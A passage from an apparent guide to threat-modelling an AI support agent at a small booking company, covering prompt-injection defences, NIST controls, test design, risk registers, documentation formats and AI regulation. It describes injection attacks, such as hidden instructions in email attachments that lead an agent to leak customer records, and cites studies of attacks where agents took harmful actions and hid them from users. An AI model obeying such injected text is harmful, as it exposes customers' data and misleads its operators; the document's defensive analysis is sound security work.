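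Checks in ordinary software have done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while a software check on the model's output let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. But the test used secrets planted in advance, which software can probably recognise more easily than the details of any customer, however they are worded.

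Anthropic's July 2026 tests of Claude Opus 5 provide the best evidence for filters and show how much models have improved. In one set of attacks, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. In a separate test with 129 browser scenarios, attacks succeeded in 11 to 15 scenarios without safeguards and in none with them. The safeguards combined a filter on incoming text with another that blocks dangerous actions, so the result also supports controlling what the agent does. Even with no successes in 129 scenarios, the true rate could still be about 2%.

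Limits on actions seem the better foundation for the booking company, because they still hold when a filter misses an email and they prevent accidents as well as attacks. A filter is worth adding afterwards because the malicious customer is an unsophisticated attacker, and *The Attacker Moves Second* recommends detectors as a limited defence against such attackers.

### What the controls cost

The largest drawback is that the agent can do less. With a read-only account, the developer can no longer ask it to cancel unpaid bookings. The Record reports that the person who proposed one fix acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

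Human approval can preserve some of this function. Van hamme and colleagues suggest running each change provisionally and making it permanent only after a person confirms it. If the developer expected 40 cancellations but saw 900 in the database, they could undo the change before customers received any notices.

Each extra check also takes time. Microsoft lists several drawbacks of securing AI systems, including slower performance, added complexity and the work of reviewing logs and approving actions.

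Too many approvals could make the control useless, because people who approve harmless actions all day are likely to stop reading what they approve. At *ToolMinimize*'s figure of 5 to 20 tool calls per request, a developer who made ten requests a day and had to approve every call would face 50 to 200 approvals a day. The developer is much more likely to pay careful attention to one bulk change a week. Microsoft therefore recommends confirmation for high-risk actions.

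### Linking AI threats to NIST controls

Organisations that already follow NIST's security rules need to connect AI threats to controls their auditors recognise. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a report for MITRE, does this in a table. Each row describes a threat, gives a related ATLAS entry and lists controls from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Each row also assigns the controls to four parts of the system (the environment, the AI platform, the model and the data) and describes the residual risk. The report identifies 100 relevant controls.

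The row for indirect prompt injection lists six controls, all for the AI platform, which means the application software, the AI software and the operating system. The booking company could apply them like this:

| NIST control | Possible use at the booking company |
|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | The email agent can see only the sender's bookings |
| AU-6, audit record review | Someone regularly reviews the agent's tool calls |
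| CM-5, access restrictions for change | The agent cannot change its own security settings |
| SI-3, malicious code protection | Software scans attachments before the agent opens them |
| SI-4, system monitoring | The developer gets an alert when the database refuses the agent's commands |
| SI-10, information input validation | Software removes hidden text from emails |

Kressel and colleagues warn that these controls have limited effect, because injected text can come from any source the organisation does not control. For excessive agency, they list least privilege, separation of duties and least functionality, which means switching off features the system does not need. They also recommend human approval for every action the AI component takes, which seems a mistake for an agent that makes dozens of tool calls a day.

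The report also gives assessors interview questions for each control. It notes that the company and its AI provider often share responsibility for a control. Anthropic can secure its own servers, for example, but only the booking company can restrict the agent's database account.

The table helps an analyst remember each type of control, but it doesn't rank the controls or show how much each one reduces the risk. It also predates the agent techniques that MITRE added to ATLAS in September 2025. OWASP's guide *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, released in November 2026, covers access controls, runtime protection and testing for agents.

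### Turning threats into tests

The analyst checks whether a control works by turning the threat into a test. The test specifies the starting conditions, the tester's actions, the number of attempts and a pass condition that software can check.

Nguyen and colleagues run each task with and without an attack. Their software then checks for definite signs that the attack succeeded, such as a changed file or a request to the attacker's server. The run without an attack matters because an agent that refused to answer any email would pass every security test.

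The booking company could run these tests on a copy of its system with invented customers. The number of attempts and the time limit are only examples.

| Threat | Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of customer records | Send emails with hidden instructions to reveal another invented customer's details | In 200 attempts, those details never appear in an outgoing email, message or web request, and the agent still answers genuine questions |
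| Access to other customers' bookings | Use the email agent's database tool directly to request another customer's booking | The tool refuses and logs the request |
| Accidental corruption of bookings | Log in with the agent's account and try to change a booking | The database refuses and the booking stays the same |
| Outage from a heavy query | Send a very slow query by the agent's usual route | The query stops within five seconds and the test website keeps working |

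Only the first test involves the model. In the others, the tester assumes an attacker already controls the model and tries the forbidden action directly. These tests are quick and give much the same result every time, so passing once is good evidence that the control works until someone changes the settings.

The first test needs many attempts, and the tester should change the wording after each failure. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks against several defences on a small model. The strongest fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attacks 41.8%. A team that tested only fixed attacks would therefore have measured about half the success rate that adaptive attacks achieved.

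A pass condition for prompt injection has to name the environment and the number of attempts, so "the model resists prompt injection" is too vague. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

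Testers should also check what the agent did instead of trusting its reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which most attacks had to cause a harmful action and hide it from the user. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. These rates are probably higher than in real attacks, because the competition gave attackers more information than they would usually have. But they show that a normal-looking reply is poor evidence that nothing went wrong. The researchers also consider agents' logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, which is another reason to have software check the result.

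Checking continues after the system goes live. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack. At the booking company, a series of refused database commands could reveal an attack before it succeeds.

### When to reopen the analysis

Microsoft describes threat modelling as ongoing work, but a single developer can't repeat the whole analysis every week. It is more practical to decide in advance which changes will require a review, and then recheck only the affected parts of the attack trees.

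A new tool can bring back a risk that earlier controls had reduced. Suppose the developer has blocked every way for customer records to leave the system, then installs a calendar plugin that can send invitations to any address. The agent could put the records in an invitation, and the theft score would return to 9 even though all the old controls still worked.

A new model can behave very differently from the old one, even if it comes from the same company. In Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards, 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, 29.7% against Mythos 5, 3.7% against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5, all with extended thinking. A more capable model is not necessarily safer, since Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between capability and resistance to attack. After a change of model, the developer should repeat the tests that depend on the model's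 behaviour, including those of ordinary tasks. Tests of which commands the database rejects can wait, because a change of model doesn't affect them.

A new data source can change who is able to attack the agent or how much damage an attack could do. If the agent starts reading public reviews, anyone who can post a review can send it instructions. If it gains access to payment records, the same email attack could do more harm, so the owner needs to rate the impact again.

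The company should also reopen the analysis after changes to permissions or security settings and after any incident. New attacks may require new tests even when the company has changed nothing, because an agent that passed its tests in January could fail against the attacks people were using by the summer. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan, which ran the public competition, had held several more rounds by August 2026.

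## What should the written threat model contain?

A written threat model should let someone who took no part in the analysis see what the analyst examined, what they found and what the company decided. At the booking company, that reader may be the developer, who a year later has forgotten why the email agent has no shell. A business this size needs only a few pages, a diagram and a risk register, which is a list of risks, kept up to date, with their ratings, owners, decisions and status.

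### The parts of the document

| Part | What it contains | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and version | The system examined, anything left out, the date, and the versions of the software, settings and model | To tell whether the analysis still fits the running system |
| Diagram | The data flow diagram with its trust boundaries | To follow a threat through the system and spot missing parts |
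| Assets | What the owner wants to protect and how bad each loss would be | To understand the impact ratings |
| Assumptions | Facts the analysis depends on, and how the analyst checked them | To know which conclusions fail if a fact is wrong |
| Threat sources | Who or what could cause harm, with a reason for each exclusion | To notice when an excluded source becomes relevant |
| Threats | One register entry for each harm and the path to it | To have something specific to fix |
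| Ratings | The scores, the reasons and the scoring rules | To update a score without starting again |
| Controls | Measures already working, listed apart from proposed ones | To avoid relying on protection that doesn't exist yet |
| Tests | Pass conditions, results and dates | To see whether the controls work |
| Open questions | What the analyst could not establish, and who will find out | To distinguish "safe" from "not examined" |
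| Decisions and sign-off | What the company will do about each risk, who decided and when | To know who answers for the outcome |

Assumptions are easy to leave out because they seem obvious to the writer. They are most useful when someone can check them. "Only the developer can give the agent orders through Telegram" is a good assumption because a tester can send an order from another account and see whether the agent obeys. "The workstation is secure" is too vague to check. The threat model should also list the register entries that depend on each assumption, so that the developer knows which ratings to revisit if the assumption is false.

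Attack trees help in a similar way when somebody outside the team discovers a new technique, because the analyst can quickly see which objectives and harms it affects. Van hamme and colleagues accept that a tree can only be as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues they used.

The threat model should list open questions, because a gap in the document is ambiguous. If there is no entry for the email plugin's source code, the analyst may have read the code and found nothing, or may never have opened it. An entry such as "Nobody has reviewed the plugin's code; the developer will do so by 15 January" removes the doubt.

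### A complete register entry

The threat is often the hardest part to write well. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) uses a template that names an actor, their access or knowledge, what they can do, the impact and the consequence. This makes the writer work out who would do what, which is easy to skip when writing only a label such as "prompt injection".

The table compares a vague entry and a usable entry for the theft of customer records. The dates, checks and entry numbers are fictional.

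| Field | Vague entry | Usable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 6 | R-06, version 2, 1 December 2026 |
| Threat | Prompt injection | A malicious customer who can email support can hide instructions in an attachment and make the agent send out other customers' records, which exposes personal data and could lead to regulatory penalties |
| Path | None | Attachment → gateway → prompt assembly → Claude → shell → production database. The records leave through a shell upload, an email, the browser or a link in Telegram |
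| Evidence | "Known issue" | On 1 December the sandbox was off, commands ran without approval and the agent's database account could read every customer's records. Nobody has tried the attack on a test copy |
| Rating | High | 9 (Very High), from a High likelihood and a High impact |
| Rationale | None | The attack takes little skill, nothing stops the email from reaching the model, and several routes out are easy. The records are personal data |
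| Existing controls | AI guardrails | None on this path. Transcripts would help an investigation afterwards |
| Proposed action | Improve AI security | Switch off the email plugin now. Build a separate email agent with no shell or browser, whose only database tool returns the verified sender's bookings |
| Test | None | The tool refuses and logs a request for another invented customer's booking. In 200 hostile emails, no other customer's details get out, and the agent still answers genuine questions |
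| Owner | IT | The developer |
| Due date | Ongoing | Plugin off on 1 December, new agent by 18 December |
| Residual risk | Low | 6 (High) if the new agent passes its tests. R-07 covers customers' text that reaches the main agent through the booking form |
| Reopen if | None | The email agent gets a new tool, model or data source, someone changes the sender check or the database permissions, or the logs show repeated refusals |

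The vague entry is true but hard to act on. A developer cannot tell what to build, and a tester cannot tell which attack to try or what would count as a pass. A manager deciding whether to pay for the work would not learn that customer records are at stake. If the company later removed the email plugin, nobody could tell from the entry whether the risk had gone, because it doesn't mention email. The word "ongoing" also sets no deadline for the work.

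"AI guardrails" is probably the most harmful phrase in the vague entry, because a reader might think a filter blocks hostile emails when the writer may have meant only the training Anthropic gave the model. Writing "None on this path" is uncomfortable, but readers are unlikely to misunderstand it.

The usable entry also has weaknesses. Its evidence comes from settings and permissions, which show that the attack path is open but not how often an attack would succeed. The residual score is a forecast until the new agent passes its tests. Anyone who doubts the score of 9 also needs to see more than the two grades behind it. Van hamme and colleagues label every attack vector in their tree with its capability fit, its chance of success and the resulting likelihood, with and without the container. They use these visible ratings and deliberately coarse grades to limit the effect of one expert's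 opinion. The register can link to the tree instead of repeating it.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

People often write "Moderate" when they mean "I don't know". A company might tolerate a moderate risk, but it should investigate an unknown one, so the register needs a separate grade for confidence. For example, the analyst could rate the chance that the agent writes a wrong database command as "Moderate, low confidence, no trials yet", and add that 300 trials on a copy of the database would give a good enough estimate.

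Some uncertainties take much less effort to resolve than others. The developer can check in five minutes whether the agent's account can change bookings, so that question should not stay in the register for a month. For a question nobody can settle, such as how many customers will turn malicious next year, the analyst can write down a range and note whether any plausible answer would change the decision.

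Assessors may also disagree about a score. Suppose one follows MATRA's likelihood table and gives R-06 a residual score of 6. Another gives it 3, because ordinary software refuses the request whatever the model outputs, so the attacker's skill at fooling the model hardly matters. They agree about how the system works but not about the scoring rule. Averaging their scores would hide that disagreement and produce 4.5, a value that appears nowhere in the risk table.

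It is better to record both scores with the assessors' names and reasons, then state which one the company is using and who chose it. The lower score seems reasonable once somebody has tried to attack the database tool directly and failed. If the assessors had disagreed about a fact, such as whether the tool checks the sender, the right entry in the register would be an open question instead of two scores.

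### Accepting a risk

In a register with only "open" and "closed", an accepted risk looks the same as one that somebody forgot, so it needs its own status and a short statement. For R-06, the statement might read:

> The developer accepts the residual risk in R-06 (score 6) until 31 March 2027. The email agent passed its tests on 18 December, and answering all support email by hand would take about ten hours a week. This acceptance ends early if any reopening condition occurs.

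The person who accepts a risk should control the money that could reduce it and answer for the harm if it happens. That rules out the analyst, who usually has neither responsibility, and any engineer whose deadline depends on the decision. A larger company can use the risk's score to determine who may accept it. For example, a team leader might accept scores of 1 and 2, a department head 3 and 4, and a director 6. Nobody would accept a 9, except for a few days while a fix is under way.

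At the booking company, the same developer finds the risks, fixes them and decides which to accept, so no one is in a position to object. Asking an outside colleague to review the accepted risks with high ratings twice a year would help a little. The developer can fairly accept the risk of lost income, but not the risk of leaking the records of customers who have not agreed to it, and the law may not leave that choice to the company.

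Acceptance of a risk needs an end date because the reasons for it become outdated. When the date passes, the entry should return to "open" until someone reviews the evidence again, because automatic renewal would defeat the purpose of the date. High risks should have shorter acceptance periods, and so should risks that depend on how a model behaves, since attackers keep improving their methods. A low risk, such as a reply that gives the wrong opening time, could safely be accepted for a year.

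### Engineers, managers and auditors

The analysis has to serve people with very different needs. The analyst should keep one register and produce the other documents from it, because separately maintained versions soon contradict each other.

Engineers need tickets in the system they already use. In its job advertisement for a *Threat Modeling and AI Security Lead*, GSPANN asks for someone who will track progress in Jira, a ticket system, and keep the documentation in Confluence, a shared wiki. R-06 would become several tickets, one of which might read: "Build a booking lookup for the email agent. Ordinary software supplies the verified sender's identity. Done when a request for another customer's booking fails and appears in the log. See R-06." The ticket gives the engineer a task and a pass condition without requiring them to read the attack tree.

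The risk's status should change only after the test in the register has passed, even if the ticket is already closed. The developer might build the lookup as described and still leave the shell connected to the new agent. Microsoft makes a related point in its measures of success, where it asks for clear, actionable mitigations, "not just documented" ones.

If the booking company grew enough to have a manager, the manager would need one page covering the worst few risks, what they could do to the business and which decisions are due. The entry for R-06 could be four sentences:

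> A customer could get our support agent to send them every other customer's booking records. We have switched off the agent's email, so staff are answering support messages by hand. Restoring it safely will take about four days of work. Please approve the work by 4 December or confirm that support will stay manual.

This leaves out Unicode, containers and capability fit but keeps the cost of doing nothing, which here is manual support. The page should also state any serious doubt in plain words, such as "we have not yet tested this", because a red square on a coloured chart would not convey it.

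An auditor should be able to trace R-06 to the decision to restrict the agent, the control, the test and a dated result, and to trace an odd database permission back to the reason it exists. Identifiers make this possible, so the test result should carry the identifier R-06, along with the version of the system tested, the tester's name and a link to the logs. Microsoft asks teams to keep prompts, context and tool use traceable, and those records can supply much of the evidence.

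### Versions and access

Teams can keep a threat model in version control, the system developers use to track changes to code, if it is in a text format. The history then shows who lowered a score, when, and what explanation they gave. Reviewers can also ask for a change to the threat model in the same review that approves a new plugin. Each version should identify the configuration it describes, because "OpenClaw, current version" will refer to a different configuration next month.

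The booking company's threat model belongs in a separate repository that the agent's account cannot open. The agent can read the files in its workspace, which contains the source code. If the threat model were stored there too, a customer who successfully injected instructions could ask for it and receive a list of everything the developer had not fixed yet. If the developer uses the agent to help write the threat model, the text will go to Anthropic and remain in OpenClaw's transcripts.

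The document should never contain passwords or working attack messages. Deleting a password from a file under version control does not remove it from the history, so anyone with an old copy still has it. The team can store sensitive test results somewhere with tighter access and refer to them in the register by identifier.

Restricting access too much also causes problems. Narayan (2026), in *Understanding the Map of Threat Modeling Through the Lens of the TM-BOM*, observes that threat models usually go out of date as soon as someone creates them, and that a developer without access to the threat-modelling tool doesn't open the model. It is reasonable to give the full register to everyone who fixes or tests the system, and the summary to managers. Customers who ask could receive the scope, the assumptions and the controls that work.

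Some organisations publish much more. OWASP's *Threat Model Library* collects peer-reviewed threat models, and one of its stated aims is "Death to security via obscurity!" W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), from the consortium that writes web standards, aims for reusable and shareable threat models for all of its specifications. Publication makes sense for open-source software and public standards because attackers can already study the design and many other people have to build on it. The booking company's settings are not public, and publishing an unfixed weakness would save an attacker some work. Once the developer has fixed the weakness and tested the fix, there is much less reason to hide it. Until then, secrecy should not lower the risk score, because a customer can try the attack without having read the threat model.

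### Model cards, system cards and AI bills of materials

An analyst can use the documents AI developers publish about their models instead of researching every component from scratch, but none of these documents can replace the threat model.

| Document | What it mainly records | What the threat modeller takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | One model's intended uses, test performance and known limitations | Uses the developer did not intend, and likely mistakes |
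| System card | A developer's tests of a new model's capabilities, safety and safeguards | Evidence for likelihood ratings, with the test conditions |
| AI bill of materials | The models, datasets, software and services in a system, with versions and suppliers | A list to check against the diagram, and a way to notice changes |

A model card describes only the model. CycloneDX, OWASP's standard format for bills of materials, can include machine-readable model cards, but the version 1.7 documentation, *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.ModelCard*, allows one only for a component that is a machine-learning model. The card therefore has no place to describe the shell or the database that the booking company has connected to Claude. It can still show where a model came from. In CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards*, the card for a fictional speech model names the earlier model it was built on and links to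 that model's card. An analyst should read both cards, since the newer model may have inherited weaknesses from the older one.

System cards are longer reports that AI developers publish with major models. Despite the name, Anthropic's system card for a Claude model cannot describe the booking company's system. Its attack test results are useful evidence if the analyst records the test conditions along with the success rate. For instance, an entry that gave only the success rate for a single attempt would make a customer who keeps trying look much less dangerous than they are.

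An AI bill of materials mainly lists what a system is made of. CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* covers the model's identity and architecture, its datasets, the software and hardware around it, and details of training and testing. It recommends identifying a model from a public repository by its exact revision, because models don't always have version numbers as ordinary software does. Two models with the same name may behave differently, so recording only "Qwen-7B" wouldn't identify exactly which model somebody tested.

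The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidelines in May on the minimum contents of such a list. The guidelines sort the contents into seven groups, which cover the list itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. The system group is the most useful to a threat modeller. It includes the flow of data between components, the outside services the system calls, and whether anyone uses customers' data to improve a model. An analyst could draw a first diagram from this information and use the answer about customers' data in a privacy analysis.

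Under the guidelines, the list should also include a *hash* of the model, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, which changes if the file changes. The booking company cannot calculate one for Claude because it never receives the model's files, so it has to rely on the name and version that Anthropic supplies. If a model's producer gives no version, the working group wants the list's author to mark the version as unknown, which is a good habit for threat models too.

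Even a complete bill of materials may reveal little about risk, because risk depends heavily on how the company has set up the system. The list also covers only what exists now. A contributor to the online discussion *Threat Models in SBOMs* argues that a threat model should anticipate even weaknesses nobody has found yet. The booking company can do that by asking what would happen if the plugin's next update were malicious.

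Small companies may struggle to get these lists from their suppliers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) argues that for wide adoption, buyers must apply pressure through contracts and purchasing rules, and suppliers need better tools and agreed standards. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) identifies four gaps that make today's formats less usable and reliable, so the analyst should check the list against the running system, as they would check a diagram.

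### Formats and tools

A developer can write a good threat model in a text editor. A standard format becomes worthwhile when other people's software has to read the result. For example, Narayan suggests that buyers in sensitive industries such as healthcare could ask vendors for ready-to-use threat models. If a hospital wanted to use the booking platform, it might ask for one.

The *Open Threat Modeling Format*, usually shortened to OTM, stores a threat model as structured text. Version 0.2.0 has sections for the project, its assets, components, data flows, trust zones, threats and mitigations. Part of R-06 would look like this:

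```yaml
threats:
  - name: Theft of customer records through support email
    id: R-06
    risk:
      likelihood: 90
      likelihoodComment: Little skill needed; no control on the path
      impact: 90
      impactComment: Personal data of every customer
    attributes:
      owner: Developer
      dueDate: "2026-12-18"
```

The comment fields are useful because they put the reason next to the rating. However, OTM uses a scale of 0 to 100 for likelihood and impact and has no rule for converting "High", so the two 90s above are arbitrary. Another team could enter 75 for the same judgement, and anyone comparing the two files would wrongly think the teams had judged the risk differently.

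OTM has no dedicated fields for a threat's residual risk, due date or acceptance. A team can put them in the free-form `attributes` section, as the example does with the due date and the specification's sample does with an expiry date. But another company's software won't recognise those labels.

Each mitigation in OTM also has a single figure for how much it reduces risk, which doesn't work well for the booking company. For example, cutting off the container's network connection lowers the theft score only when combined with other controls. A single percentage can't express that dependence, so the reasoning has to stay in the attack tree.

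CycloneDX has a wider scope. Version 1.7, defined in Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025), covers software, services, known vulnerabilities and machine-learning models, but a threat model has to be a separate document that the bill of materials links to. A CycloneDX proposal would add threats, weaknesses, data flow diagrams and attack trees to the format, and would cover everything that OTM can hold.

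That work is part of version 2.0, which CycloneDX planned to release in autumn 2026, with approval from the standards body Ecma International expected in December. A threat model or risk register can then be a standalone document. The format distinguishes inherent risk (before controls), residual risk and target risk (the level the company is aiming for). R-06 could show a starting score of 9 and a target of 6 without anyone mistaking the target for a score the company has already achieved.

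Two other features of version 2.0 suit AI threat models unusually well. First, it records what an agent may do, including which tools the agent may use and where a human must approve, alongside what people have seen the agent do. A shell command among the new email agent's observed actions would be an immediate warning. Second, it records the author, evidence and level of confidence for every conclusion, and conflicting conclusions can appear together. The file could therefore keep both the 3 and the 6 that two assessors gave R-06.

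Tools for writing threat models are more limited than these formats. OWASP Threat Dragon is an open-source program for drawing data flow diagrams and attaching threats to them. According to Leo and colleagues, who work at Amazon Web Services (AWS), it suggests standard STRIDE threats based on the element's type and where data crosses a trust boundary. AWS's own Threat Composer guides the user through writing individual threat statements, but the user has to supply the content. Neither tool produces attack trees, so an analyst using MATRA would have to keep them elsewhere and link them by identifier.

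Threat Dragon saves its models as structured text and checks them against a schema, which defines the fields a file must have. According to OWASP, the program warns about a problem but still loads the file, and a separate command-line checker can give the details. A team that exchanges files automatically should run that checker and reject any file that fails, because nobody will see the warning.

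A file can pass schema validation and still be wrong. In OTM, each zone has a trust rating from 0 to 100, and a higher number should mean a more trustworthy zone. The specification's own sample gives the internet 20 and the private zone for protected components 15. Both numbers are valid, so a schema would accept them, and only a person who understands the system would notice that they are the wrong way round.

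## Which records do laws and standards require?

The AI laws of the EU and several US states require detailed risk records mainly from companies that build high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and from the developers of the largest models. They do not require the booking company to write a threat model for its email agent. But if the company has customers in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation requires it to document any breach of personal data and to write an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

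Most of the detailed guidance for ordinary AI systems is voluntary. Two documents deal directly with threat modelling: the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) and ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard EN 304 223. A contract can make a voluntary standard compulsory, for example if a hospital requires the booking platform to meet EN 304 223. The largest AI developers also publish their own safety commitments, which they can rewrite.

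| Instrument | Whom it covers | Main records | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly providers, who develop these systems or sell them under their own name | Risk management, technical documentation, logs | Law, but the duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models | Evaluations, risk assessments, incident reports | Law, already applies |
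| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Published safety framework, incident reports | Law, in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports | Law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar records, plus independent audits | Law, takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
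| UK government code | Developers and operators of AI systems | Threat analysis, design records, audit trail | Voluntary |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers and operators of AI systems | Almost the same as the UK code | Voluntary |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation | Risk tolerance, unmeasured risks, residual risks | Voluntary |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Any organisation | Cybersecurity priorities for AI | Voluntary; preliminary draft published in December 2025 |
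| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Risk and impact assessments, management approvals | Voluntary, with certification available |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | No fixed set; guidance on managing risk | Voluntary, without certification |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Safety framework, model reports | Voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act |
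| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Risk reports | Company commitment |

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Many guides to the AI Act now give the wrong dates. The law firm Cooley explains that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to start. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the regulation moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

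The booking company's support agent is not a high-risk system, but it would become one if the developer also had it sort job applications that arrive by email, because filtering job applications is a high-risk use. A company that changes a system's purpose in this way takes on the duties of a provider.

Article 9 of the Act requires a documented risk-management process that continues for the life of the system. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks, evaluate them in normal use and foreseeable misuse, take account of experience after launch, and adopt measures in response. The Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas the booking company's impact ratings mostly reflect damage to the business, so the developer could not simply reuse them. If an agent ranked older applicants lower, for example, that might be the most serious risk in the file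 even if it cost the company nothing.

The provider must also judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The overall judgement is harder to document, because MATRA scores each scenario separately and has no rule for combining the scores. A few paragraphs of reasoning would probably serve better than an invented total. The Act also requires the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. "No leaks in 200 hostile emails" could be one such threshold, if the developer writes it down before running the test.

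Article 11 requires technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into use, and the provider must keep it up to date. It includes:

- the system's purpose, versions and architecture
- the data used to develop it
- the arrangements for human oversight
- the cybersecurity measures
- test reports, with dates and signatures
- a description of the risk-management process
- changes over the system's life

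The provider keeps this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into use, and keeps automatic logs for at least six months. Small companies may use a simplified form. A good threat model would supply the diagram, the security tests and part of the risk analysis. It would not usually show how accurately the agent judges different groups of applicants, so the developer would need separate evidence of that.

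Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names several attacks, including poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model err. Such inputs include prompt injection, though the article doesn't use that term. For example, a job applicant might hide the words "rank this candidate first" in a CV.

The delay gives providers more time, but some evidence is hard to recreate later. A developer can redraw a diagram in 2027 but probably won't remember why they gave the agent access to a particular folder in 2026. Anyone already building a high-risk system would benefit from recording design decisions and test results now.

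### The largest models

The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the systemic risks, document and report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and tampering. The Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a larger enforcement role.

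The Act gives little detail about risk reports on such models. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is much more specific. A developer that signs it writes a safety framework, which describes how it will assess and limit systemic risk, and then sends the AI Office a report on each model. In that report, the developer has to explain why it considers the risks acceptable. Signing is optional, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to show that it meets the Act's duties.

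US states have their own laws for frontier developers. California's SB 53 requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection and incident reports within 15 days. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will also require published frameworks, but will allow only 72 hours for reporting a critical safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. These audits could be more valuable than another published framework, because an auditor can check whether a company did what it said it would do.

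### The UK code and EN 304 223

The UK government wrote its code partly as a basis for an international standard. The resulting standard, EN 304 223, is still almost identical to the code. ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

Both texts use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. A company that ignores a "shall" in a voluntary document has not broken the law, but it cannot honestly claim to follow the document. The provisions apply mainly to *Developers*, who create or adapt AI systems, and *System Operators*, who deploy them. Anthropic is a Developer. The booking company is a System Operator and probably also a Developer, because it built a new system by connecting the agent to its database and email.

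Under the central provision, both groups "shall analyse threats" to their systems and manage the security risks. They "should" also review and update the threat model regularly, so a scheduled annual review is only a recommendation. But the company "shall" carry out threat modelling and risk management for any security risks that a new or changed setting creates. The booking company would therefore need a new analysis if it switched off OpenClaw's sandbox, even if it had completed its annual review the day before.

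The examples of AI attacks in this provision are less helpful to the booking company. They are data poisoning, model inversion (working out facts about the training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in that data). All three concern training data, and the company trains no models. An analyst who used them as a checklist would miss the company's main threat, indirect prompt injection, although both documents mention it in their introductions.

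The documentation provisions cover much more than the threat model:

| Record | Operative verb | What it could mean at the booking company |
|---|---|---|
| The need for the system, its security risks and the plan to reduce them | "shall" | A page written before the developer connects the agent to email |
| An inventory of assets and how they connect | "shall" | The asset list and the data flow diagram |
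| An audit trail for models, datasets and prompts | "shall" | Which Claude model and system prompt the agent used on a given day |
| The reason for using a poorly documented component | "shall" | Why the company chose the community email plugin |
| Logs of system and user actions | "shall" | The agent's tool calls and the developer's orders |
| A log of changes to system prompts and model settings | "should" | The version history of the agent's instructions |

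The change log is only a recommendation, which is odd because the company could hardly keep the required audit trail for prompts without recording when they changed. It should treat the change log as a requirement too.

Another provision conflicts with the usual caution about publishing unfixed weaknesses. If a Developer cannot resolve a threat, it shall tell System Operators, who shall tell users. The explanation should include detailed descriptions of the risks, the possible effects and what people can do. Taken literally, this could lead the booking company to tell customers the best way to attack its system, and some of them might use it. The company could reasonably tell customers that an AI agent reads their email, that hidden text might mislead the agent, and that they shouldn't send passwords or card numbers. It doesn't need to explain which attachments an attacker could use.

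Neither document requires a diagram in a particular notation, a rating scale or a named person who accepts each risk. This flexibility suits small companies, but a company could meet the threat-modelling provisions with a fairly weak threat model. ETSI has a separate document, TS 104 216, on how to check whether a system meets the standard.

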